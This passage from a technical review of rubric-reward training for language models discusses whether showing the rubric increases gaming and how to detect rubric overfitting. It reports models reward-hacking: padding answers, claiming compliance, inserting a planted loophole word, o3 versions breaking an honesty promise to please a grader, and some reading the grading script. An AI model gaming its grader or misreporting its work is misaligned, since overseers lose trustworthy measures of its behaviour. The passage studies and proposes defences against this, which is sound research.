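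The science result depended heavily on the choice of judge, as DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compared the same pairs of answers and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Training raised the policy's ResearchQA score from 51.8 to 62.9, so its answers covered more of what scholarly questions call for. But at most 1% of the answers DeepSeek preferred passed a separate check for unnecessary or repeated material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek evidently rated the additional content as worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Some readers of a literature review would agree with DeepSeek. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA because its answers sometimes left out less common methods.

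Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward in medicine but had no detectable benefit in science, where criteria ask for derivations and calculations. The science policy therefore had to add real content to gain points, so its answers became long but remained substantive. Science rubrics also had about 7 criteria per question, compared with about 30 in the other domains, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

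The untrained model is also an imperfect standard for medicine. Its appropriateness was high partly because it gave cautious answers that avoided bad advice. Those answers left out most of what the question called for, so its coverage was only 26.6. The two judges split on whether ProRubric improved on it. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek chose the ProRubric policy about two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 80% of the time.

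The researchers describe the remaining gap as a trade-off between coverage and appropriateness, but their own imitation run suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. The model trained on sample responses scored 66.3 for appropriateness and matched ProRubric on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, scoring 35.1 to ProRubric's 34.7. Its scores fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on a medical licensing test where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

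## Whether showing the rubric to the policy increases gaming

Padding and hedging are ways to try to satisfy a rubric the policy can't see. Showing the policy the rubric would remove the need for them, but it would also reveal exactly which features to imitate.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Models that read a flawed rubric often exploit the flaw immediately. But when researchers showed policies the rubric early in training and then withdrew it, the policies did about as well on held-out physician criteria as policies that never saw the rubric.

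### Four kinds of exposure

A rubric can influence a policy by four routes:

- The policy reads the rubric in its prompt during training, and the judge scores its response on the same criteria.
- A teacher model reads the rubric, and the policy learns from the teacher's answers or predictions.
- The trained model reads the rubric in its prompt at use, for example when a student pastes in the marking criteria for an essay.
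- Only the judge reads the rubric, and the policy learns about it through the reward.

Most of the policies described so far learned through the reward alone, without seeing the rubric. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gave their judge supporting material that the policy also never saw. The policy still earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

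Developers can't always hide the criteria from the policy. In He and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, where the policy claimed to have met every requirement, the user's instructions already contained most of the rubric.

### Testing the arguments

One argument for hiding the rubric is that a policy can't exploit a criterion it hasn't discovered. Suppose a judge gives credit for an unusual word that appears in one response out of 100,000. A training run that samples 512 responses per step would produce the word about once every 195 steps, so the policy might never learn to use it. A policy that is shown the criterion can use the word in its first response.

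The usual reply is that a policy can learn the criteria from the reward anyway, and the CHERRL experiments showed that this is often true of criteria that apply to every prompt. A criterion specific to a single question is much harder to discover. For example, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their strong judge improved far less on specific facts than on safety disclaimers.

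Showing the rubric should therefore matter most for criteria specific to one prompt. For example, the rubric for the nursemaid's elbow question rewards the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy is unlikely to learn this requirement without seeing the rubric, but if the rubric is in its prompt, it can learn a general habit of copying required phrases into its answers, which works on every question.

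Another argument for hiding the rubric is that a policy that sees it can repeat its wording. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, found that models keep track of the wording. They gave two Qwen3 reasoning models medical questions with the rubrics, and told the models to address the criteria without referring to them. One model's reasoning explicitly referred to the rubric in 70% of cases, and the other's did in 73%. One model, asked about a thyroid disorder that causes attacks of muscle weakness, went through 30 criteria by number and noted that it should include exact phrases such as "rebound hyperkalemia".

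An answer can work through the rubric's criteria and still have substance, as a conscientious student's might. Gaming becomes a risk when the judge accepts the rubric's wording in place of the content. Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests that GPT-4o-mini often does this, so a policy trained with it as the judge could get a lot of reward by repeating the criteria.

The main argument for showing the rubric is that it makes the task clearer. Rezaei and colleagues measured how much an untrained model's score rises when it can read the rubric:

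| Model | Medicine, question only | Medicine, with rubric | Science, question only | Science, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

These gains of 31 to 46 points are much larger than the 10.4 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained on new medical questions after five passes of GRPO training with a hidden rubric, although a stricter judge graded that test. But the models in the table saw the same criteria that the judge used to grade them, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain is better content and how much is imitation of the criteria. Having judges compare the two sets of answers without a rubric could help separate the two effects.

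Showing the policy the rubric should also reduce hedging, because a policy that can see which position the rubric rewards gains nothing by covering both. Padding should become less useful too, although a rubric with 30 criteria would still encourage a long answer. But if the rubric rewards the wrong position, the policy earns more reward by adopting it confidently.

### Showing the rubric early and then withdrawing it

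*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning (RuscaRL), which puts some of the rubric's criteria into the policy's prompt at first, then removes them. The criteria are meant to help the policy discover better answers, not to reduce gaming. If a policy almost never writes a good answer to a question, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce.

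The share of the criteria that response $i$ in a group of $G$ receives is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ is the fraction of training completed. The second factor spreads the help unevenly within a group. With 14 criteria and eight responses, the first response is written with all 14 in the prompt, the next with 12, and so on down to none. The first factor withdraws the help over time. With the usual settings, $\alpha=125$ and $t_0=0.2$, it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between 15% and 25% of the way through training.

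The update then treats every response as if the policy had written it from the question alone. If a response written with ten visible criteria gets a high reward, training makes that text more likely when no criteria are visible.

Zhou and colleagues compared RuscaRL with ordinary training on a hidden rubric and with a version that kept the whole rubric in the prompt throughout. They used the same kind of rubric reward for all three and trained separate policies for medicine and writing. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, two other medical tests and a writing benchmark.

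| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 | 45.2 |
| Rubric hidden | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 53.7 |
| Rubric always visible | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.1 |

The policy trained with the rubric always in its prompt scored much lower on HealthBench than the one trained without it. The test prompts almost certainly left the rubric out, since even an untrained model scores far higher when the criteria are in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy came to depend on the rubric. Another of their experiments supports this. When they changed RuscaRL's update to train the policy to write each response with the criteria still in the prompt, the HealthBench score fell from 56.4 to 45.7.

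Depending on the rubric is different from gaming it. A policy that games HealthBench-style criteria should score well on them, but this one scored poorly. It may have learned to follow a list of criteria without gaming them, but not what to write when there is no list. The penalty also varied between tests. On LLMEval-Med, the policy that was always shown the rubric scored within half a point of the one that never was. With a different starting model, the always-shown policy scored higher on WritingBench than the hidden-rubric policy.

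RuscaRL's results support the argument about discovery. Zhou and colleagues compared how likely the trained and untrained models were to write the trained model's test responses. The average probability per token more than doubled for 321 of RuscaRL's responses and 45 of the hidden-rubric policy's. Seeing the criteria led the policy to write text it would otherwise have rarely produced, and it could lead a policy to exploits in the same way.

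If showing the rubric to the policy increases gaming, flaws in the rubric should do more damage to a policy that is shown the rubric than to one that isn't. Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on deliberately damaged rubrics. The table shows how many points lower each scored on HealthBench than when trained on the original rubrics.

| Change to the rubrics | Rubric hidden | RuscaRL |
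|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria added | −8.3 | −6.6 |
| Contradictory criteria added | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| Half the criteria removed | −8.8 | −8.3 |

Only the contradictory criteria hurt RuscaRL more, and the differences are small. But these flaws mostly make the reward less informative. None offers an easy way to earn points, so the experiment provides little evidence about loopholes.

Zhou and colleagues base RuscaRL's schedule on the educational theory of scaffolding, which holds that learners benefit from structured help with tasks slightly beyond their ability and that teachers should withdraw the help as competence grows. The two works they cite, from 1976 and 1978, concern tutoring and child development. These works give a reason to remove a rubric once a learner can manage without it, but they don't show whether students who receive the marking criteria learn more or only tailor their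 work to the criteria. A closer parallel would be a study in which only some students receive the criteria and teachers who don't know the criteria mark all the work.

### RuscaRL on the physicians' criteria

The held-out physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provide a better test of gaming. The researchers trained a RuscaRL policy with the same medical prompts, judge and weighted sum as their hidden-rubric policy, then scored both policies on those criteria. They also trained a policy whose teacher saw the rubric, with no judge supplying rewards.

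| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Rubric hidden | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| RuscaRL | 26.7 | 32.1 | 11,900 |
| Rubric shown only to a teacher | 41.7 | 25.6 | 4,700 |

RuscaRL, which shows the policy the rubric early in training, and hidden-rubric training produced almost identical results, including the same loss of appropriateness and fourfold increase in length. This is the closest available comparison of visible and hidden rubrics that measures outcomes other than the training criteria. It gives no sign that early exposure increases or reduces gaming.

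Each method had three runs, and RuscaRL's ranged from 24.6 to 29.5, so the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of four or five points in either direction.

The policy also saw the rubric only briefly. If the researchers kept the usual schedule, the rubric was gone from the prompts by about step 75 of 300. The policy would then have trained for about 225 more steps under the same conditions as the hidden-rubric policy, which may have erased any earlier difference between them. Measuring appropriateness just before the rubric was removed would show whether there was a difference.

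### Showing the rubric only to a teacher

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* uses a method similar to the distillation warm start in *OPD Before RL*, where a teacher that reads the rubric predicts each next token of the policy's own response. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, however, the teacher is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and no reinforcement learning follows the distillation.

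Self-distillation uses no judge during training, which avoids about a million gradings on the medical data. Rezaei and colleagues trained each of four models with both self-distillation and GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge, and graded the results with GPT-5.4. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most configurations were run only once, so the two methods are effectively tied.

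The answers themselves differed more. At the end of training, the Qwen2.5 policies trained with GRPO wrote answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as those from the policies trained with self-distillation. Rezaei and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 extract the medical claims from answers to 300 HealthBench questions and decide which were false. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Policy | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share false |
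|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16 | 4.9 | 31% |
| Self-distillation, step 450 | 26 | 9.1 | 35% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 38 | 17.3 | 45% |

GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the exact shares are uncertain. But it checked both sets of answers the same way, and self-distillation produced fewer false claims at every stage tested after training began.

This advantage shouldn't be credited to showing a teacher the rubric, because self-distillation also removes the judge, and a policy can't learn to exploit verdicts it never receives. A better judge also narrowed the difference in scores. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GRPO nearly matched self-distillation in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 against 35.9), though GRPO's answers were still longer.

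Self-distillation nearly doubled the number of false claims per answer, so the incomplete rubric still had an effect without a judge. This is probably because a teacher given a rubric full of content requirements predicts fuller answers, and the policy learns to attempt them even though it lacks the extra facts.

The similar policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 12 points of appropriateness, less than half the loss under hidden-rubric training. But its coverage fell slightly below the untrained model's, so it may have lost less appropriateness mainly because it learned less. Its training responses were also limited to 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the limit for the other policies, which would have kept its answers shorter.

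How the teacher passes on what it learned from the rubric seems to matter. Compliance claims became common after a policy imitated a rubric-aware teacher's finished answers and then trained with a judge, but they remained rare after distillation from the same teacher. Rezaei and colleagues faced a related problem because their reasoning models kept citing criteria by number. They excluded the reasoning from the training signal so that the policy wouldn't learn to cite criteria it couldn't see, which also improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

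### Flawed rubrics in the prompt

In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) tested what models do when they read a rubric with an obvious loophole. The experiment involved no training. He gave five models creative-writing tasks with a detailed style rubric, followed by what looked like part of the grader's code. The code would give the maximum score to any response containing a certain word, such as "exorbitant".

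The models used the word in 59% of cases on average. Gallego then had each model criticize its own response using the rubric, rewrite the rubric, and do the task again with the new version. After that, the word appeared in 3.2% of responses. He also tried telling the models not to game the rubric, which was much less effective.

| Model | Flawed rubric | Flawed rubric with a warning | Rewritten rubric |
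|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The rewriting didn't harm the responses. A judge that used the original rubric, without the loophole, gave the new ones equal or higher scores.

Two coding agents showed the same pattern. Gallego added a note to their configuration files stating that an internal benchmark measured whether they ended every text with a particular flourish, such as a question to the user. One agent added the flourish in 63% of cases and the other in 75%. After the agents rewrote the files, neither added it, although each agent had only eight trials.

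This is the clearest evidence that exposure can increase gaming. A model that could read the loophole used it more than half the time, without any training. A policy trained on a hidden rubric might never find it, because an arbitrary word would rarely appear in a film review by chance.

The rates probably overstate how readily models exploit a rubric without being told to. The writing prompt told them to produce text that "maximizes the score in the previous rubric", so a model that included the word was following an instruction. Adding one word also does almost no harm to the text. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would leave out important content or make a false claim for the same reward.

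The success of the rewriting, too, may simply reflect how the planted code was labeled. The label read "INTERNAL, do NOT release this", and the next prompt asked the model for a version of the rubric to use with other language models. A model could have removed the code because of the label, without recognizing it as a flaw. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler than the ones he planted. For instance, a rubric that rewards too much content has no suspicious line to delete.

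### How training changes the response to a grader

Gallego's models differed in how often they used the loophole, and training may be one reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research studied how a model's sensitivity to its grader changes during reinforcement learning. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

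The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no example to copy. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models may disbelieve such statements or recognize them as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

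A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues always gave another party the opposite preference. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours a feature and the other party opposes it, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies show the feature, the measure is

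$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model tends to side with the grader. Before using the method on o3, the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

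| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks that measured harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though unevenly across tasks. Preferences changed much less when neither party was the grader. In a separate test on GPT-OSS-120B, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

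These results suggest that showing the same rubric could have little effect on a model that has had little reinforcement learning and a large effect on one that has had a lot. The effect can also be good. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. A model that follows its grader closely should therefore benefit more from a sound rubric, but also do more harm with a flawed one.

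The study is only indirect evidence about rubric rewards, because the documents described one general preference at a time rather than a list of weighted criteria, and the tasks involved programming. The promise test compared only two versions of one model. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the same model without the documents. The study also doesn't show that hiding the grader prevents this sensitivity. Some o3 versions searched for and read the grading script in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal such behaviour.

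### A comparison that would answer the question

None of these experiments combined a rubric that stayed visible throughout training, a fixed judge and reward, and a measure of gaming. Zhou and colleagues met the first two conditions but measured only benchmark scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a better measure than benchmark scores, but it studied RuscaRL, which withdraws the rubric early. Self-distillation has no judge, and Gallego's experiment didn't train the models.

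A direct test would train five groups of policies with the same questions, judge, reward and number of steps. They would differ only in what the policy reads next to the question:

- nothing
- the rubric, throughout training
- the rubric, for the first fifth of training
- the rubric in different words, throughout training
- the rubric for an unrelated question, throughout training

The paraphrased rubric gives the policy the same criteria in different words. If visible rubrics increase gaming because policies copy phrases that the judge recognizes, the paraphrase should reduce the effect. The unrelated rubric tests whether a long list in the prompt changes the answers even when its content is useless.

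The researchers would also plant two loopholes, as in CHERRL: a written criterion that rewards an odd phrase, and a preference that exists only in the judge. If the difficulty of finding loopholes is what limits gaming, policies that see the rubric should find the written loophole sooner. They shouldn't find the judge's preference any sooner, because it isn't in the rubric.

Each policy would answer new questions with and without a rubric in the prompt, since Zhou and colleagues found that a policy can come to depend on having one. A panel of stronger judges would count false credits, and experts who had not seen the rubric would compare the answers. The researchers would also record length, compliance claims and how many phrases each answer shares with the criteria.

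It would be fairer to compare the policies at the same reward and ask whose answers the experts prefer. Comparing them at the same training step would be misleading, because policies that can read the rubric would start with much higher rewards. If the results varied as much as RuscaRL's did on the physicians' criteria, five runs per group, or 25 in all, would usually be enough to detect a difference of about five points, but not one of two or three.

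## Detecting rubric overfitting with held-out criteria, other judges and blinded experts

Training on a rubric nearly always raises the score on that rubric, whether or not the answers improve. *Rubric overfitting* means that the gains disappear when the criteria change or when other judges or experts grade the answers. To detect it, an evaluator has to make at least one of these changes and check whether the gains remain.

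### Why new prompts are not enough

The usual check for overfitting, testing a model on examples it didn't train on, catches memorized answers but can miss overfitting to a rubric. A policy trained on a rubric reward mostly learns habits that carry over to new prompts, such as adding a disclaimer or covering every related topic. If the same kind of rubric and the same judge grade the new answers, these habits raise scores as much as they did in training. This is how Yang and colleagues' science policy could score so well on new questions while a stronger judge scored it far lower.

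### Changing one part of the evaluation at a time

A rubric score depends on the response, the criteria and the judge. An evaluator can save a policy's responses to new prompts and then rescore them with only the criteria or only the judge changed, so any difference in the results comes from that change. *Held-out criteria* apply to the same kind of task but are never used in the training reward.

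| Change | What stays the same | What it suggests if the gain disappears | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Kind of rubric, judge | The policy memorized answers | False credits, gaps in the rubric |
| Another judge | Responses, rubric | The training judge gave false credits | Gaps in the rubric, errors that both judges make |
| Held-out criteria | Responses, judge | The training rubric left something out or rewarded the wrong things | False credits, gaps that both rubrics share |
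| No rubric | Responses, judge | The rubric doesn't capture overall quality | Preferences that the judge shares with the policy |
| Experts without the rubric | Responses | Either the judge or the rubric was at fault | Errors the experts overlook, small differences |

Every test should include the untrained model's responses, because judges differ in strictness. Suppose the training judge's score rises from 40 to 80 during training, while a second judge's rises from 25 to 35. The final scores differ partly because the second judge is stricter. The gains are easier to interpret. Only 10 of the 40 points gained with the training judge carried over to the second judge.

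Keeping the judge the same is just as important when the criteria change. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge scored the same medical answers on two sets of held-out criteria, and training raised one score and lowered the other. The judge's strictness can't explain changes in opposite directions. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise used the same three judges with and without the rubric, so a change of judge didn't cause the reversal they found in medicine.

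### How to run a blinded comparison

Most of the experiments described so far used other language models to evaluate the trained policies. Human experts can notice faults that no model or rubric would catch, but their expectations can also influence them. They should know neither which model wrote an answer nor what the training rubric contained, because an expert who has just read 30 criteria may favour the answer that covers them. A sound comparison could work as follows:

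1. Choose new prompts and fix their number before anyone sees a result.
2. Take one answer from each policy, generated with the same settings, without selecting the best of several.
3. Remove the models' names and put the two answers in random order.
4. Have at least two experts judge each pair independently, without the rubric.
5. Ask which answer is better overall before asking about accuracy, clarity or other qualities. Detailed questions can otherwise act as a rubric.
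6. Record the length of both answers.
7. Report the share of pairs that the trained policy won, its uncertainty, the number of ties and how often the experts agreed.

Having experts compare the final policy with the untrained model shows whether training helped overall. They should also compare the final policy with an earlier version to find out whether training went on too long.

Randomising the order prevents one policy from always appearing first. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) used a stricter method to compare human-written and machine-written reviews of 30 research papers. Two evaluators judged each pair of reviews in opposite orders, so if both tend to favour whichever review comes first, their votes cancel out.

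The number of pairs determines how small a difference the study can detect. If the trained policy wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table shows the width of this interval when the two policies are equally good. The last column gives the true win rate that a study of each size would distinguish from 50% about four times in five.

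| Pairs | 95% interval around 50% | Win rate it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | ±16 points | 72% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 64% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 60% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 54% |

Several verdicts on the same pair don't count as several pairs, because experts who read the same two answers tend to agree. If $m$ experts judge each of $n$ pairs and $\rho$ is the correlation between their verdicts, the study is worth about

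$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. With 100 pairs, three experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 188. More pairs therefore usually help more than more experts per pair, though a study needs some repeated judgments to measure agreement at all.

Raw agreement can be misleading. If two experts each choose the trained policy 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

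$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts who agreed on 79% of these pairs would have a kappa of 0.5.

Length needs separate attention because rubric training often makes answers longer. One option is to fit

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{L_T}{L_U}$$

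where $p$ is now the probability that the trained policy wins a given pair, and $L_T$ and $L_U$ are the lengths of the trained and untrained policies' answers. The constant $a$ then estimates the preference when both answers are equally long. This figure should appear next to the ordinary win rate and not replace it. If training tripled the length of the answers, users will get the long answers, and an adjusted win rate describes a policy that doesn't exist.

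### Research plans compared by experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare a rubric-trained policy with its untrained version. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned to write research plans for goals that a language model had extracted from published papers. Each goal had a ten-item rubric, and a frozen copy of the untrained policy graded the plans.

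The reward had two safeguards. For each rubric item, the judge had to list which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or wasting effort. The item earned credit only if this list was empty. Because plans had grown much longer in early experiments, a plan of more than 750 words also lost one point, the most the rubric could give it.

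Claude 4 Sonnet also graded the plans during training, but its scores were not used as rewards. They rose with the training judge's scores until about step 120, then began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the training judge. Goel and colleagues therefore used the checkpoint from step 100.

Twenty-five machine learning experts, ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners, took part in the human study. They compared the two plans for each of 100 goals, three of them for each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy's plan.

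| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall preference has an uncertainty of ±5.3 points, so chance can't explain it. The experts rated the trained policy's plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the untrained policy's, so in this case the plans that improved on the rubric also improved in the experts' judgment.

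The experts' low rating for feasibility also supports using a held-out judge. It agrees with the held-out judge, Claude, which recorded a decline on the guideline about cost and effort during training, while the training judge recorded an improvement.

All three experts preferred the same plan for 33 of the goals, and for 31 of those it was the trained policy's plan. This adds little to the 70% result, even though the proportion is higher. If each expert had chosen the trained policy's plan with a probability of 0.7, regardless of the goal, all three would have chosen it for about 34 goals and rejected it for about 3. The experts therefore showed little sign of agreeing about individual plans beyond their general preference for the trained policy, although tied scores may have hidden some agreement.

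Goel and colleagues also compared the experts' majority verdicts with those of three leading models that used the same guidelines. The kappa was only 0.297. A panel of models that agrees this weakly with experts may still rank two policies correctly over many prompts, but it is poor at predicting which of two particular answers an expert would prefer.

The experts also graded the plans against the rubrics and rated the rubrics' quality, so the order of these tasks matters. An expert who read a rubric before choosing a plan was no longer blind to it. Nobody carried out the plans, and the experts saw no plans from later in training. Comparing plans from step 100 with plans from, say, step 200 would have tested whether Claude's scores diverged because the plans were getting worse.

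### Judges that preferred AI-written paper sections

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether language models recognize expert writing. They removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models judged which version was better, seeing each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, they preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

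These results show a failure of the judges only if the original sections are better. Li and colleagues selected high-quality papers and expected a good judge to prefer the originals, a reasonable expectation, though it may not hold for every section. Their blind human comparisons were between two models and didn't include the originals. *on slop 1*, a LessWrong post, describes a small test in which its author blindly ranked human-written text against a model's rewrites. The author preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model judge preferred it in 5%. There was only one human rater, so the result could reflect personal taste.

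Li and colleagues then tried to produce rubrics that scored the originals higher. They gave a language model the instructions for generating rubrics and the cases where the resulting rubrics had scored the AI-written section higher, and asked it to revise the instructions. After several rounds, the new rubrics scored the originals higher, even for papers not used in the revisions. The first rubrics had listed the paper's claims and results, so sections that summarized the whole paper scored well. The revised rubrics gave more credit for choosing what belonged in the section.

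They trained Qwen3.5-27B on the revised rubrics with a larger Qwen model as the judge, created a second set of rubrics against the trained policy, and trained again. They kept a third set out of training. GPT-5.6 then graded sections for new papers, so the final test used new prompts, a different judge and, for the third set, new criteria. The scores below are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

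| Writer | First rubrics (used in training) | Second rubrics (used in training) | Third rubrics (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The trained Qwen policy gained 3.2 points on the first set of rubrics and 1.2 on the held-out set. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9 points on the first set but tied with it on the held-out set. Li and colleagues ranked each writer by its lowest score, which put the policy first with 9.6 against Claude's 9.4. But Claude's lowest score came from the first set, which only the Qwen policy had trained on. On the held-out rubrics alone, the policy improved considerably but didn't surpass the best other model.

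The second set shows that rubrics tuned to favour expert writing may stop favouring it. When GPT-5.6 applied them, eight of the ten models tested scored higher than the human originals.

Li and colleagues also judged texts from the trained and untrained policies themselves, blind to which policy had written each one. On sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained policy 16 times to 2. In a separate story-continuation experiment, the trained policy won 19 times to 1. Meta researcher Jason Weston announced the work in September 2026, a month before the full report, saying "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) notes that this claim rested on 38 human judgments and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

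Even so few judgments are enough to establish the direction of the preference, because both exact 95% intervals are above 50%. They run from 65% to 99% for the paper sections and from 75% to almost 100% for the stories. The 16-point uncertainty with 38 pairs would matter if the policies were close.

The choice of raters is the bigger weakness. The researchers didn't know which model had written each section, but they knew what the rubrics rewarded. They had concluded that AI-written sections tend to summarize the whole paper, and they preferred the policy that had learned to avoid this. They may well be right, and they knew the subject better than anyone because they had written the papers. But ratings from experts who hadn't worked on the method would be more convincing, especially if those experts also compared the trained policy's sections with the originals.

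Writing Wikipedia sections was a harder test. Training raised the policy's rubric score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. GPT-5.6 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own writing.

### The self-internalization gap

Experts can't check a policy every 25 steps, and a panel of leading models is expensive. The *self-internalization gap*, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It measures how close the policy's ordinary answers are to the answers it would give if it could read the rubric:

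1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Compute how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Compute how probable it finds the same answer from the question alone.
4. Average the difference per token.

For $N$ questions with $K$ answers each, the gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\log\pi(y_{ij}\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_{ij}\mid x_i,r_i)}{|y_{ij}|}$$

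where $x_i$ is a question, $r_i$ its rubric, $y_{ij}$ an answer written with the rubric visible and $|y_{ij}|$ its length in tokens. The gap is normally negative, because the policy finds these answers more probable when it can see the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.2, and the rubric makes a typical token about 22% more probable. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in view.

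In the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing to the end. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score did not indicate when this peak occurred. The same pattern appeared with the larger policies, and Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out growing answer length as the explanation.

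A plausible reason is that the policy learns early in training to include what the rubrics usually require, which brings its ordinary answers closer to those it writes with the rubric. They stop getting closer once the policy starts to earn false credits with vaguer statements. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

The correlations make the signal look more precise than it is. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly even if they peak at different times, so comparing when they peak is a better test. An error of up to 100 steps is large in a medical run of about 450 steps. The signal is still useful for early stopping, since a developer could save the policy every 25 steps and have a panel or experts check only the few versions near the signal's peak.

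The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it is defined with the rubric as the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the final policy.

### Searching the training log for gaming

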